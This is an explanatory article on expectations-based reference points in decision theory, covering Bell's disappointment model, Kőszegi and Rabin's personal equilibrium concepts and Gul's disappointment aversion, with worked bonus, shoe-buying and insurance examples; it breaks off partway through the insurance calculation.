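# Expectation-based reference points and the incentive to manage one's own expectations

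## Utility measured against what one expected

Expectations-based reference dependence is the idea, from economics and decision theory, that people value an outcome partly for what it is and partly for how it compares with what they expected. In an example from David Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985, reprinted in 1988), an employee receives a $5,000 bonus. The employee will be delighted if they expected no bonus, but disappointed if they expected $10,000.

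The same is true of lotteries. Bell pointed out that someone who wins $10,000 as the top prize may be much happier than someone who gets $10,000 as the lowest prize. Most financial decision analysis cannot account for this difference because it assumes that people like equal dollar amounts equally well. Bell also suggested that people who particularly dislike disappointment may learn to be pessimistic about the future. If a lower expectation makes the same result feel better, an agent has a motive to manage its own expectations, and the extent to which it can do so becomes important.

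### The formula

Bell and a few others built theories of choice on disappointment in the 1980s. The version that much later work builds on came from two economists, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, in which people think in gains and losses from some reference point and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. To this they added the ordinary value of the outcome itself:

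u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome and r is the reference point, the level against which the agent judges c a gain or a loss. The term m(c) is consumption utility, the value of the outcome apart from any comparison. The second term is gain–loss utility, the extra value or disvalue of doing better or worse than r. The function μ (mu) converts a gap in consumption utility into a feeling of gain or loss, and in its simplest form it consists of two straight lines that meet at zero:

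μ(x) = ηx when x is zero or more
μ(x) = ηλx when x is negative

The number η (eta) is the weight on gain–loss utility. If η were zero, utility would depend only on consumption, not on expectations. The number λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. It is greater than 1, so a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases. In Kőszegi and Rabin's general version, μ can also flatten out further from the reference point, so that the first dollar of a shortfall hurts more than the hundredth. The straight-line version leaves this out and is much easier to calculate with.

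Suppose money is measured in thousands of dollars, with m(c) = c, η = 1 and λ = 2. The employee who expected nothing gets 5 from the money and another 5 from the pleasant surprise, for a total of 10. The employee who expected $10,000 gets 5 from the money but loses 2 × 5 = 10 to disappointment, for a total of −5. An employee who expected exactly $5,000 gets 5. The disappointed employee is worse off than a colleague who expected nothing and received nothing, whose total is 0. This ranking holds only when ηλ is greater than 1.

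With η = 1 and λ = 2, a dollar above the reference point raises total utility by 1 + η = 2, and a dollar below it lowers total utility by 1 + ηλ = 3. The overall ratio of losses to gains is therefore 1.5 rather than 2, because consumption utility treats gains and losses alike.

### When the expectation is itself uncertain

People rarely expect one definite number. An employee might think a bonus of zero and a bonus of $10,000 equally likely, and then the reference point is a lottery. Kőszegi and Rabin's rule is to compare the actual outcome with every outcome the agent thought possible, and to weight each comparison by its expected probability. If the outcome is also uncertain, the rule averages over all pairs of outcome and reference. With F for the probability distribution of outcomes and G for the reference lottery, the formula is:

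U(F|G) = ∬ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c)

Their own illustration is an outcome of $50 when the agent had expected a gamble between $0 and $100. The $50 feels like a gain next to $0 and a loss next to $100. Suppose the two were equally likely, measure money in single dollars, and keep η = 1 and λ = 2. The comparison with $0 contributes half of +50 and the comparison with $100 contributes half of −100, which makes −25. Add the 50 of consumption utility and the total is 25. Repeating the exercise for other expectations, and for an agent who receives the gamble itself, gives this:

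| What the agent expected | Utility of a certain $50 | Utility of a coin toss for $0 or $100 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain $0 | 100 | 100 |
| A certain $50 | 50 | 25 |
| The coin toss | 25 | 25 |
| A certain $100 | −50 | −50 |

The two middle rows show that expecting a risk makes it easier to accept. Both expectations have the same average, but the agent who expected a certain $50 clearly prefers to get it, while the agent who expected the coin toss does not care which of the two it gets.

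This would not happen if the agent compared outcomes only with the average of what it expected, as in Bell's theory when utility is linear in money. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, compare the two rules and treat them as different psychologies of gain and loss. There is some support for the mixed feelings in Kőszegi and Rabin's rule. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, cite an experiment by Jeff Larsen and colleagues in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported positive and negative emotions at the same time. In 2006, Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence on whether the negative emotions outweigh the positive ones, as loss aversion implies.

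Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, apply the formula to an investor who trades over many periods. Their reference point is what they call an independent copy of the investor's final wealth, meaning a second random draw with the same probabilities but unconnected to what the market actually does. One can picture the averaging as the investor comparing the result with what the same strategy might have earned in some other run of the market.

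### Why expectations and not the status quo

Before 2006, economists usually assumed that the reference point is the status quo, or what a person already has. Most of the evidence seemed to support this. In the best-known experiments, people who have just received an object demand more to give it up than others will pay to get it. Kőszegi and Rabin replied that the people in virtually all of these experiments plausibly expected to keep what they had, so the results are equally consistent with a reference point based on expectations. The two theories make different predictions only when people expect a change.

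In their examples, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 sees a loss rather than a large gain over present wealth. Someone who misses a concert feels worse for having expected to go, and a patient who hears that a painful dental procedure is unnecessary feels relief. Neither had a concert or a dental procedure to begin with, so a theory that uses the status quo as the reference point would have to treat them like people who never expected anything. Similarly, a taxpayer who expected to pay $30,000 will count a bill of $20,000 as a gain, even though the taxpayer still has to pay it.

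These appeals to intuition are fairly persuasive. They show that expectations matter in some cases, but not that nothing else matters. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves call it an extreme assumption that expectations fully determine the reference point.

They also had a methodological reason for tying the reference point to expectations. A researcher who can pick any reference point can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Requiring the reference point to be what the agent expected, and those expectations to be accurate, removes most of that freedom.

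### Yesterday's expectations

The expectations in the formula are lagged. Kőszegi and Rabin define the reference point as the beliefs a person held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before the outcome. Suppose someone has long expected to receive $100 and learns, five minutes beforehand, that it will not come. The person believes the news at once but still feels the missing money as a loss five minutes later, because preferences do not change the instant beliefs do. With the numbers used above, the utility is −200, but it would be zero if the reference point had adjusted as soon as the person's beliefs did.

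The theory would have very little content if the reference point did not lag behind the agent's beliefs. The agent usually knows the outcome by the time it arrives, so a reference point that matched current beliefs would equal the outcome, and the agent would experience no gain or loss.

The lag also limits what an agent can do about its expectations. Someone who starts bracing for bad news five minutes before it comes is too late to change the expectations it will be compared with. It is less clear how early they would need to start, and Kőszegi and Rabin concede that choosing the right notion of "recent" takes judgment. A shopper who has thought about a pair of shoes for weeks enters the shop with old expectations about the price, while one who first thinks of buying them on seeing them in the window has only the price on the tag.

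### Why lower is better

Kőszegi and Rabin's first proposition includes the result that, for a fixed outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier. The rest of the subject depends on this result. Their proof in the appendix is the single word "Obvious", and the argument is fairly simple. When r falls, m(r) falls too, so the difference m(c) − m(r) rises. Since μ is an increasing function, utility also rises.

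One reference lottery is lower than another if, for every amount of money, its chance of paying that amount or less is at least as large, and for some amounts larger. This ordering is called first-order stochastic dominance. In the table, the coin toss is a lower expectation than a certain $100 and a higher one than a certain $0, and utility changes accordingly. The ordering does not rank the coin toss against the certain $50, so the proposition does not apply to that pair.

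When the agent is going to beat its expectation, lowering the expectation by one unit of consumption utility adds η to its utility. When the agent is going to fall short, the same reduction adds ηλ, which is more under loss aversion (λ > 1). Loss aversion therefore makes low expectations most valuable to agents who are about to be disappointed, but the incentive to lower expectations would exist even if λ were exactly 1.

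The employee who is about to receive $5,000 will have a utility of 5 after expecting $5,000, 10 after expecting nothing, and 15 after expecting to pay a $5,000 fine. If μ is made of straight lines, lowering the expectation further always raises utility. Gollier and Muermann (2006) raise this objection to Bell, who had taken the expectation as given, in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*. They argue that if disappointment is all that expectations bring, everyone would prefer to hold the most pessimistic expectation possible. Most people do not seem to hold such expectations, and a theory of this kind has to explain why.

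Part of the answer may be that the outcome isn't fixed, because expectations affect what people do. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model of a taxi driver, a driver who expected to earn less in the morning is less willing to keep working in the afternoon, whatever the driver actually earned. Low expectations spare the driver some disappointment but may cost an afternoon's income.

It is also unclear whether the gain is real. Kőszegi and Rabin's approach suggests that the formula measures how well off people feel, but they themselves give reasons to be wary of this interpretation. For example, people may pay too much attention to gains and losses because they underestimate how quickly they will adapt. For most of their survey, O'Donoghue and Sprenger use "preferences" only for what predicts behaviour. On that reading, the proposition implies only that people will act as if low expectations were worth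 having, not that low expectations are good for them.

### Three ways to change an expectation

An agent that wants a lower reference point might plan or choose differently, change what it learns and when, or believe something the evidence does not support. These methods are easy to confuse because all of them can lower the agent's expectations, but they have very different downsides.

A change of plan usually changes the outcome too. An employee who decides not to apply for a promotion will stop expecting it, but will also not get it. The proposition about fixed outcomes does not settle whether this is worthwhile, because the employee has given up some consumption utility to avoid the risk of falling short of expectations. If expectations have to be accurate, the employee also cannot plan one thing and expect another. Kőszegi and Rabin build that requirement into their concept of personal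 equilibrium, a plan the agent is willing to carry out once it expects to do so. Their 2007 paper adds the case of someone who commits long enough before the outcome for the choice to become the reference point. A person who buys insurance well in advance expects to pay the premium by the time it is due, and so does not feel it as a loss.

When an agent can't affect an outcome, learning about it early doesn't change it. Suppose an employee can ask in March what the December bonus will be, and zero and $10,000 are equally likely. The average expectation starts at $5,000, and the answer is equally likely to lower it to zero or raise it to $10,000. If beliefs are accurate, the possible changes always average to zero, so nobody can use news to lower expectations on average. But the employee can choose when any disappointment comes, and whether it comes all at once or in stages. In *Reference-Dependent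 Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) study an agent that cares about this choice because each change in its beliefs about the future brings its own gain or loss.

The remaining way to lower an expectation is to believe something unsupported. The bonus can then stay the same while the expectation falls, so the proposition applies fully. Gollier and Muermann let their agent choose probabilities that differ from the true ones. They avoid universal pessimism by adding the pleasure of looking forward to good things, which low expectations would spoil. O'Donoghue and Sprenger are sceptical of models in which people choose their expectations freely. They think it unlikely that a person could come to hold expectations far from what is likely to happen, and they point out that freely chosen beliefs restore some of the freedom that modellers lost by requiring expectations to be accurate.

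An artificial agent may have both a forecast, which is its stated or internal prediction of how well it will do, and an aspiration level, which is the result it aims for or treats as good enough. The two can differ, but for the taxi driver they are nearly the same. A driver who generally makes around $200 a day probably aims for about $200, and one who generally makes $300 probably aims for about $300.

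## The view that a rational agent can only expect what it will do

An employee who is about to receive a $5,000 bonus would feel better if they had expected nothing. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the employee cannot choose to expect nothing, because agents have rational expectations. Their beliefs match the true probabilities of everything that may happen to them, including their own future choices. An employee who knows that the bonus is coming expects it, and a shopper who is going to buy a pair of shoes cannot enter the shop expecting to leave without them. Agents can choose only among plans that they will carry out.

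Kőszegi and Rabin admit that this is an extreme version of the realistic idea that people have some ability to predict what they will do, but the argument for it is good. A shopper might plan to refuse the shoes at a high price but, after living with the plan for a week, be willing to pay. With enough self-knowledge, the shopper would have foreseen this and never expected to refuse. Kőszegi (2010) adds in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* that the assumption requires less of people than ordinary game theory does, because the agent has to predict only its own beliefs and behaviour, not those of other players.

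Kőszegi also points out that people who get utility from their expectations might want to be irrational, whereas people who care only about outcomes never do. This is a difficulty for the theory because it assumes accurate expectations in the very people who have a motive to distort them. The best reply is that a motive is not enough to make expectations inaccurate. An employee may want to believe that no bonus is coming, but wanting this will not make the letter announcing it less convincing.

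### Why aiming low stops paying

If expectations are accurate, the reference lottery has the same probabilities as the outcome. Take any two possible results, x and y. The agent is exactly as likely to get x and compare it with y as to get y and compare it with x. One comparison is a gain and the other is a loss of the same size, and the loss counts for more. When the gain–loss function consists of two straight lines, average gain–loss utility is

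−½ η(λ − 1) E|X − Y|

where X and Y are two independent draws from the lottery, measured in consumption utility, and E|X − Y| is the average distance between them. This number is never positive, and it is zero only when the outcome is certain. For the earlier coin toss between $0 and $100, with η = 1 and λ = 2, the formula gives −25, which is why expecting and getting the toss was worth only 25.

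A lower reference point would still make the agent happier with a given outcome, but the agent can no longer lower what it expects without lowering what it gets. Its pleasant surprises also never outweigh its disappointments on average. It can still look for plans whose outcomes vary less.

Expecting and getting a certain $30 is worth 30, which is better than expecting and getting the coin toss. But an agent that expected the $30 would value the coin toss at 50 + 35 − 30 = 55 and would switch to it. Because the agent knows this, it cannot plan on the $30.

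### Plans that survive being expected

The formal test for a personal equilibrium, or PE, is simplest when the agent knows in advance which options it will have. An option F is then a PE if, for every other available option F′,

U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F)

An agent can correctly expect to choose F if, with that expectation held fixed, no other option is better than F.

There may be several such plans. A preferred personal equilibrium, or PPE, is a PE that also satisfies

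U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F′)

for every other PE F′. In this comparison, the reference point moves along with the plan, whereas in the first it stays fixed at F. Most of the odd results below come from this difference.

The general definition covers an agent that does not yet know its options. Let Q be the agent's probabilities over the menus it might face, and let a plan pick an option F_l from each menu D_l. The reference point is the overall lottery G = ∫F_l dQ(l), which combines uncertainty about the menu with the uncertainty within each option. The plan is a PE if U(F_l|G) ≥ U(F′_l|G) for every option F′_l on every menu D_l. A PPE is a PE with the highest U(G|G).

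To check a plan, one works out the lottery it would produce, takes that lottery as the reference point, and considers each menu in turn. The plan fails if the agent would want to deviate on any of them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) renamed PE "unacclimating personal equilibrium" because the agent chooses too late for the reference point to adjust to the choice.

### Buying shoes at a known price

Kőszegi and Rabin's main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes. The shoes are worth 1 in consumption utility and cost p, in the same units. The shopper counts gains and losses in shoes separately from those in money, so an unexpected purchase counts as both a gain of shoes and a loss of money.

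Let η = 1 and λ = 3, so that losses weigh twice as much as gains overall. In a 2004 working version of their paper, Kőszegi and Rabin take this ratio from Tversky and Kahneman's work.

First suppose the shopper expects to buy. Buying brings no surprises and is worth 1 − p. Leaving without the shoes brings a loss of 1 in shoes, which counts as −3, and a gain of p in money, for a total of p − 3. The shopper carries out the plan if 1 − p is at least p − 3, that is, if p is at most 2.

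Now suppose the shopper expects not to buy. Leaving is worth 0. Buying is worth 1 − p in consumption, plus 1 for the unexpected shoes, minus 3p for the unexpected expense, for a total of 2 − 4p. The shopper sticks to the plan if this total is at most 0, that is, if p is at least 0.5.

| Price | Expects to buy: buying / leaving | Expects not to buy: buying / leaving | Personal equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
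| 0.4 | 0.6 / −2.6 | 0.4 / 0 | Buy |
| 0.8 | 0.2 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0 | Buy; don't buy |
| 1.5 | −0.5 / −1.5 | −4 / 0 | Buy; don't buy |
| 2.5 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −8 / 0 | Don't buy |

At prices below 0.5 the only PE is to buy, and at prices above 2 the only PE is not to buy. In general, the limits are (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) and (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). Between them, a shopper will do whichever they expect to do. At a price of 0.8, one shopper may buy and another with identical tastes may not, and both will have predicted their own behaviour correctly.

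PPE determines which plan the shopper follows. Planning to buy is worth 1 − p and planning not to buy is worth 0, so the shopper buys at any price below 1, the value of the shoes. At a price of exactly 1, the two plans tie.

### Certain outcomes

The shoe example is a special case of a general result. Kőszegi and Rabin proved that when the agent knows its menu, every option on it is certain, and the gain–loss function consists of two straight lines, a PPE is an option with the highest consumption utility. The agent then behaves exactly like one with no reference point.

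The first step of the proof shows that c, the option with the highest consumption utility, is a PE. An agent that expects c and switches to something else may gain in some respects, such as money, but it must lose at least as much in others, because no option has a higher total. Since losses count for more than gains, the switch cannot help. The second step compares c with the alternatives before any expectation has formed. An option that an agent expects and gets for certain produces no gain–loss utility, so its value is just its consumption utility, which is highest for c. Choosing at random among the options doesn't help either, because the spread of outcomes produces losses that outweigh the gains on average.

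In a predictable world, an agent that follows its preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) gains nothing by managing its expectations, because it already does as well as it could if it did not care about them. This holds only if the agent reaches the preferred equilibrium. A shopper who already expects to pay 1.5 for shoes will pay it and end up with a utility of −0.5, because leaving without the shoes would be worse.

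### A shopper who would rather not have the chance

Uncertainty about the price changes the result considerably. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost 0.5, and the shopper learns the price only in the shop. A plan now specifies what to do at each price. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the possible plans have the following results.

A shopper who expects never to buy would value free shoes at 2 and leaving without them at 0, so they would take the shoes. The shopper would not follow any plan to refuse free shoes, because the shoes cost nothing.

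A shopper who expects to buy only if the shoes are free has a one-half chance of shoes in their reference point. If the price turns out to be 0.5, leaving without the shoes gives a utility of −1.5, half the loss the shopper would feel if they had fully expected to get them. Buying gives 0.5 of consumption utility, 0.5 from gaining shoes that were only half expected, and −1.5 from the unexpected expense, for a total of −0.5. This is better than −1.5, so the shopper buys, and this plan fails too.

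A shopper who expects to buy at both prices gets a utility of 1.25 from free shoes and −0.25 from shoes at 0.5. Leaving gives −2.75 at either price, so buying at both prices is a PE, and it is the only one. Kőszegi and Rabin note that this holds for any η above 0 and any λ above 1.

The expected utility of this plan is

0.75 − η(λ − 1)/8

The 0.75 is the value of the shoes minus the average price of 0.25. The other term is the utility lost to the spread in prices, where the average distance between two draws of the price is also 0.25. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the total is 0.5, so the shopper is still glad of the opportunity. But if η(λ − 1) exceeds 6, the total is negative, and the shopper would be better off if the shop were closed.

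The plan of never buying would be worth 0, but the shopper cannot make themselves expect it. When they see a pair of free shoes, their expectations are already set and taking the shoes cannot change those expectations, so they take the shoes. Because they knew beforehand that they would do this, they arrived half attached to owning a pair, and this attachment makes them pay when the price is 0.5. A shopper who could commit to a plan early enough would take its effect on their expectations into account, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's choice-acclimating personal equilibrium.

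Kőszegi treats this as a kind of time inconsistency, in which a later self will not carry out an earlier self's favourite plan. This usually happens because the two selves want different things, but here they need not. In his example, a diner gets 2 from expecting and eating a light meal, and 1 from expecting and eating a rich one. Expecting a light meal but eating a rich one would give 3, and expecting a rich meal but eating a light one would give 0. Whatever the diner expected, eating the rich meal is better by 1. A diner with self-knowledge therefore expects the rich meal and gets 1, although both selves agree that 2 is better.

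In the two-price example with η = 1, the trap requires a loss-aversion coefficient λ above 7, which means that losses weigh more than four times as much as gains overall. That is well above the usual two-to-one estimate, but *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev, 1997) cites a 1979 study by Fishburn and Kochenberger in which utility was on average almost five times as steep below the reference point as above it.

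But the threshold is high because the prices in the example are very favourable. In the 2004 version, Kőszegi and Rabin show that when η = 1, λ = 3 and the price is uniformly distributed over a fairly narrow range, never buying is a PE as long as the lowest price is at least 0.5, but buying at every price is the only PE if the lowest price is even slightly below that. So if the price is uniformly distributed between 0.48 and 1.20, the only PE is to buy at every price.

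The unravelling starts because the shopper will buy below 0.5 regardless of what they expected, and the chance of such a price is about 3 percent. That small chance makes them slightly attached to the shoes, so they become willing to pay up to 0.52. A shopper who expects to buy up to 0.52 will pay up to 0.54, and so on until they buy even at 1.20. The average price is 0.84, which leaves 0.16 of consumption utility, but the spread of prices lowers utility by 0.24, so expected utility is −0.08. Quite ordinary loss aversion is therefore enough to make a rational shopper worse off for having the chance to buy.

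### Where the idea came from

Economists had already studied beliefs that both affect utility and have to come true. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti argued in 1989 that traditional game theory is poorly equipped for players whose motives depend on beliefs, such as people who care about emotions or about what others think of them (as recounted in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Dynamic psychological games*, 2009). Their psychological Nash equilibrium, like a PE, requires that every player does the best they can given their beliefs and that all the beliefs are correct.

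The shopper, however, is not playing against anyone. In the 1989 framework, a player's utility could depend only on beliefs about other players' strategies, and Kőszegi and Rabin thought it impossible to restate their model in those terms. The field has since widened to include preferences that depend on a person's own beliefs as well as those of others, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2022) survey in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*.

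*Loss aversion equilibrium* (Shalev, 2000) brought reference points into games. Each player's reference point is a single number that must equal the player's expected utility when results are measured against it. If a coin toss pays 0 or 4 and each unit of shortfall costs one extra unit of utility, the consistent reference point is 4/3, because half of (0 − 4/3) plus half of 4 is 4/3. This is below the average payoff of 2 because the player already allows for disappointment.

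Kőszegi and Rabin say that PE results from applying Shalev's concept to one person who has the utility function they propose. Shalev proved that when each player makes one decision without receiving any news first, it makes no difference whether a player who considers deviating holds the reference point fixed or lets it move. A shopper with Shalev's utility function who knows the price therefore buys below 1 and leaves above 1, so between 0.5 and 2 only a price of 1 has two equilibria. The wide range of self-confirming expectations in the shoe example comes from Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function, which counts shoes and money separately.

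A reference point that is a lottery can also produce such ranges without separate counting, when only money is at stake. Suppose an agent with η = 1 and λ = 2 chooses between a certain $49 and a coin toss for $0 or $100. If it expects the $49, it values the $49 at 49 and the toss at 26.5. If it expects the toss, it values the toss at 25 and the $49 at 22.5. In both cases the agent chooses the option it expected, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

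Kőszegi's general definition allows expectations to affect utility in any way, not only through gains and losses. In the first of two periods, the agent may make a choice and then forms an expectation that it cannot later change. In the second, it makes a choice, taking that expectation as given. In a personal equilibrium, the self in each period does the best it can, and the expectation matches what the second self will do. The definition applies to Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, and also to a person whose pessimism leaves them too listless to exercise or study, so that their life turns out as badly as they expected.

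### Does an equilibrium always exist?

An agent that can only expect what it will do needs at least one expectation that it would fulfil. Kőszegi proved that such an expectation exists if the agent can randomize among its options and some technical conditions hold. In the proof, each expectation determines a set of best choices, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that for at least one expectation, the expected choice is in that set. A PPE also exists under these conditions.

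An agent that doesn't randomize may have no expectation that it would carry out. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from a knee injury who can train hard alone, train with a motivating trainer, do a mediocre job or not train at all. With the utilities he assigns, an athlete who expects to use the trainer would rather train hard alone, one who expects to train hard alone would rather do a mediocre job, and one who expects to do a mediocre job or not to train would rather use the trainer.

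Investors who trade over many periods pose a harder problem, because their strategies respond to everything that has happened so far. In December 2025, Carassus and Rásonyi proved that both PE and PPE exist in such markets, including incomplete ones, where investors cannot hedge every risk. As far as they knew, nobody had addressed the question before. They assume, among other things, that price movements are bounded, that utility has an upper limit, and that the gain–loss function is smooth. Smoothness rules out the kink at zero that makes small losses hurt more than small gains please. Their theorem therefore does not cover the straight-line function of the shoe example, and they leave such functions to future research.

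Existence is better established than uniqueness. Carassus and Rásonyi note that an earlier result shows PE is not unique in general, and they do not know whether PPE is unique in their markets. But for the shoe shopper, Kőszegi and Rabin proved in 2004 that there is only one PE if the possible prices are spread out thinly enough. The shopper will then certainly buy at some prices and refuse at others, which limits how attached to the shoes they can be.

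### Who picks the equilibrium?

When there are several equilibria, the theory needs a reason for the agent to end up in the best one. Kőszegi and Rabin offered none in the 2004 version, writing of the shoe shopper that "no obvious equilibrium selection rule presents itself". PPE appeared in their 2006 paper. They argued for it on the grounds that an agent's expectations about its own behaviour come from its plans. If it is free to make any plan that it will follow, it will presumably make its favourite one.

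This is convincing for a shopper deciding in the morning whether to go out for shoes, but less so for the pessimist, who would be better off expecting to exercise and study yet may be unable to form that expectation. Kőszegi himself doubted in 2010 that people can always select the best equilibrium, and in his general definition neither self chooses the expectation.

Timing is a further obstacle, because the better equilibrium is available only before the expectation settles. A shopper who has expected for weeks to pay 1.5 may realise on the way to the shop that not buying would have been a better plan. By then, leaving without buying is worth −1.5 and buying is worth −0.5, so buying is still the better choice.

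At prices between the two limits, there is also a PE in which the shopper buys with a particular probability. With η = 1 and λ = 3, that probability is (2p − 1)/(p + 1), or one third at a price of 0.8. Kőszegi and Rabin call this equilibrium unstable. A shopper who thinks a purchase slightly more likely than that prefers to buy, and one who thinks it slightly less likely prefers to leave. An expectation that adjusts towards current preferences will therefore drift towards certainty of buying or certainty of not buying, even if the shopper does not select an expectation.

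The probability therefore acts as a tipping point. It equals one half when the price is 1, and it rises with the price. So a shopper who starts out thinking the two choices equally likely will drift towards buying when the price is below 1 and towards leaving when it is above 1, which are the PPE choices. A shopper with a strong habit may start on the wrong side of the tipping point. At a price of 1.5, for example, the tipping point is 0.8, so someone who starts out 90 percent sure of buying will end up paying too much.

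If the agent does select its equilibrium, it is managing its expectations. At a price of 1.5, expecting to leave rather than buy raises its utility from −0.5 to 0. At a price of 0.8, the more hopeful expectation of buying is better, raising its utility from 0 to 0.2. In both cases, the agent adopts a belief because it will be better off holding it. This isn't self-deception, because each belief is true once the agent holds it. The agent couldn't have worked out from the evidence which belief to hold, so adopting one is more like making a decision than a forecast.

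The agent can also change its expectations indirectly, by changing its options. Suppose Kőszegi's athlete has no trainer and can only train hard, do a mediocre job or not train. If the athlete doesn't randomize, the only equilibrium is not to train, which is worth 4. If the trainer replaces the mediocre job as an option, the only equilibrium without randomizing is to train hard alone, which is worth 16. The athlete never uses the trainer, but with one available, the athlete can no longer expect not to train.

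## The view that choosing sets the expectation, so hope can be worth avoiding

An agent that decides early enough will have adjusted its expectations to its decision by the time it learns the outcome. Someone who buys a raffle ticket a month before the draw comes to expect a chance of the prize, while someone without a ticket expects nothing. An agent that foresees this can judge each option together with the expectation it creates. It may then turn down a chance of winning to avoid the hope that comes with it.

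### Disappointment as a cost of gambling

The disappointment theories of the 1980s already worked this way. In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell imagines someone who holds an even chance of $2,000 or nothing and can swap it for a sure $950. The swap costs $50 on average, but the person may still want it, because it removes any possibility of disappointment.

Bell's reference point is the average of the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. A loser falls short of the average by p(x − y), and each dollar of shortfall costs d in disappointment. A winner beats the average by (1 − p)(x − y), and each dollar of surplus adds e in elation. Averaged over winning and losing, the lottery is worth

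px + (1 − p)y − (d − e)p(1 − p)(x − y)

If d and e are equal, disappointment and elation cancel out and the lottery is worth its average. If d is larger, the lottery is worth less than its average. For the $2,000 coin toss the deduction is 500(d − e), so anyone whose d − e is above 0.1 will take the $950.

This explains a well-known puzzle from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. Of 95 people, 80 percent preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. But when the chances were 25 percent for the $3,000 and 20 percent for the $4,000, 65 percent preferred the chance at $4,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, because dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option is better. Disappointment can account for it, because winning nothing is a serious disappointment after an 80 percent chance of $4,000 but is what one expected after a 20 or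 25 percent chance. Wang (1989), in *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, calculates that Bell's formula produces both majority choices if d − e is between about 0.31 and 0.65.

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, developed a similar theory independently. Their reference point is the lottery's average utility rather than its average in dollars, so the theory also covers people for whom extra money matters less as they get richer. As Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, write it, the value of a lottery is

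E[u(w)] + E[D(u(w) − E[u(w)])]

where w is the outcome, u is its basic utility, and D turns the difference from the average into elation or disappointment. The function D need not be made of straight lines, so a large disappointment can hurt more than in proportion to its size.

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, uses the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good as the lottery. Outcomes below that amount are disappointing and get extra weight β (beta). The definition is circular, because the agent needs the lottery's value to know which outcomes are disappointing and needs to know which outcomes are disappointing to find the value. But the circle has exactly one solution. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*,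 give it as the number v that satisfies

v = [Σ u(x)p(x) over outcomes above v + (1 + β) Σ u(x)p(x) over the rest] / [1 + β × the probability of the rest]

With β = 2, losing counts three times as much as winning, so a coin toss that pays $0 or $100 is worth $25.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) connects Gul's theory to a statistical method that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. Gul's v is the forecast that minimises the average squared error when overestimates are weighted 1 + β times as heavily as underestimates.

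### The whole lottery as the reference

Kőszegi and Rabin added their own version in 2007. An option F is a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, or CPE, if for every other available option F′,

U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F′)

The same comparison picks out the preferred personal equilibrium, but here it covers every option on the menu, including those the agent would no longer want after coming to expect them. The agent has already committed, so any later wish to switch doesn't matter. The reference point is the entire lottery, so with straight-line gains and losses and linear consumption utility, an option is worth its average minus the same penalty for spread as before, ½η(λ − 1)E|X − Y|.

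For lotteries with only two outcomes, this is the same as Bell's formula with d − e = η(λ − 1). The theories differ when there are three outcomes. In the table, d − e = 1 for Bell, β = 2 for Gul, and η = 1 and λ = 2 for CPE, so that all three value the coin toss at $25.

| Theory | Reference point | Coin toss for $0 or $100 | Equal chances of $0, $50 and $100 | 10 percent chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
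| Bell | The average | 25 | 33.3 | 1 |
| Gul | The certainty equivalent | 25 | 30 | 3.6 |
| CPE | The whole lottery | 25 | 27.8 | 1 |

In the three-way lottery, Bell's agent feels nothing on getting $50, because $50 is the average. Gul's agent isn't disappointed by $50 either, because the lottery is worth only $30 to it. The CPE agent has mixed feelings about the $50, and missing the $100 hurts it twice as much as avoiding the $0 pleases it.

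Masatlioglu and Raymond (2014), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, proved that the theories hardly overlap. An agent whose choices fit both CPE and Gul's theory, or both CPE and the straight-line version of Bell's and Loomes and Sugden's, must be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no reference point. One way to tell CPE and Gul's theory apart is to find two lotteries that an agent likes equally and offer to pick between them at random. Gul's agent likes this mixture as much as either lottery, while a CPE agent never likes it more and may like it less. Many experiments use only lotteries with two outcomes, which makes it hard to tell which theory fits best.

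### Insuring against an even chance of losing $100

An insurance decision shows how much commitment matters. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, an agent has a 50% chance of losing $100 and can fully insure against it. Let the premium be π dollars, with π ≤ 100, and let η = 1 and λ = 3.

Suppose the agent cannot commit and expects to go uninsured. If it does so, it loses $50 on average. A quarter of the comparisons between outcome and expectation are gains of 100, and a quarter are losses of 100, which count triple:

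U(uninsured | expected to be uninsured) = −50 + ¼(100) − ¼(300) = −100

If it buys insurance after all, the premium is a gain compared with losing $100 and a loss compared with losing nothing:

U(insured | expected to be uninsured) = −π + ½(100 − π) − ½(3π) = 50 − 3π

Going uninsured is a personal equilibrium if −100 ≥ 50 − 3π. This holds when the premium is at least $50.

Now suppose the agent expects to insure. Paying the premium brings no surprise and is worth −π. Going without insurance saves π if nothing goes wrong and costs an extra 100 − π if something does:

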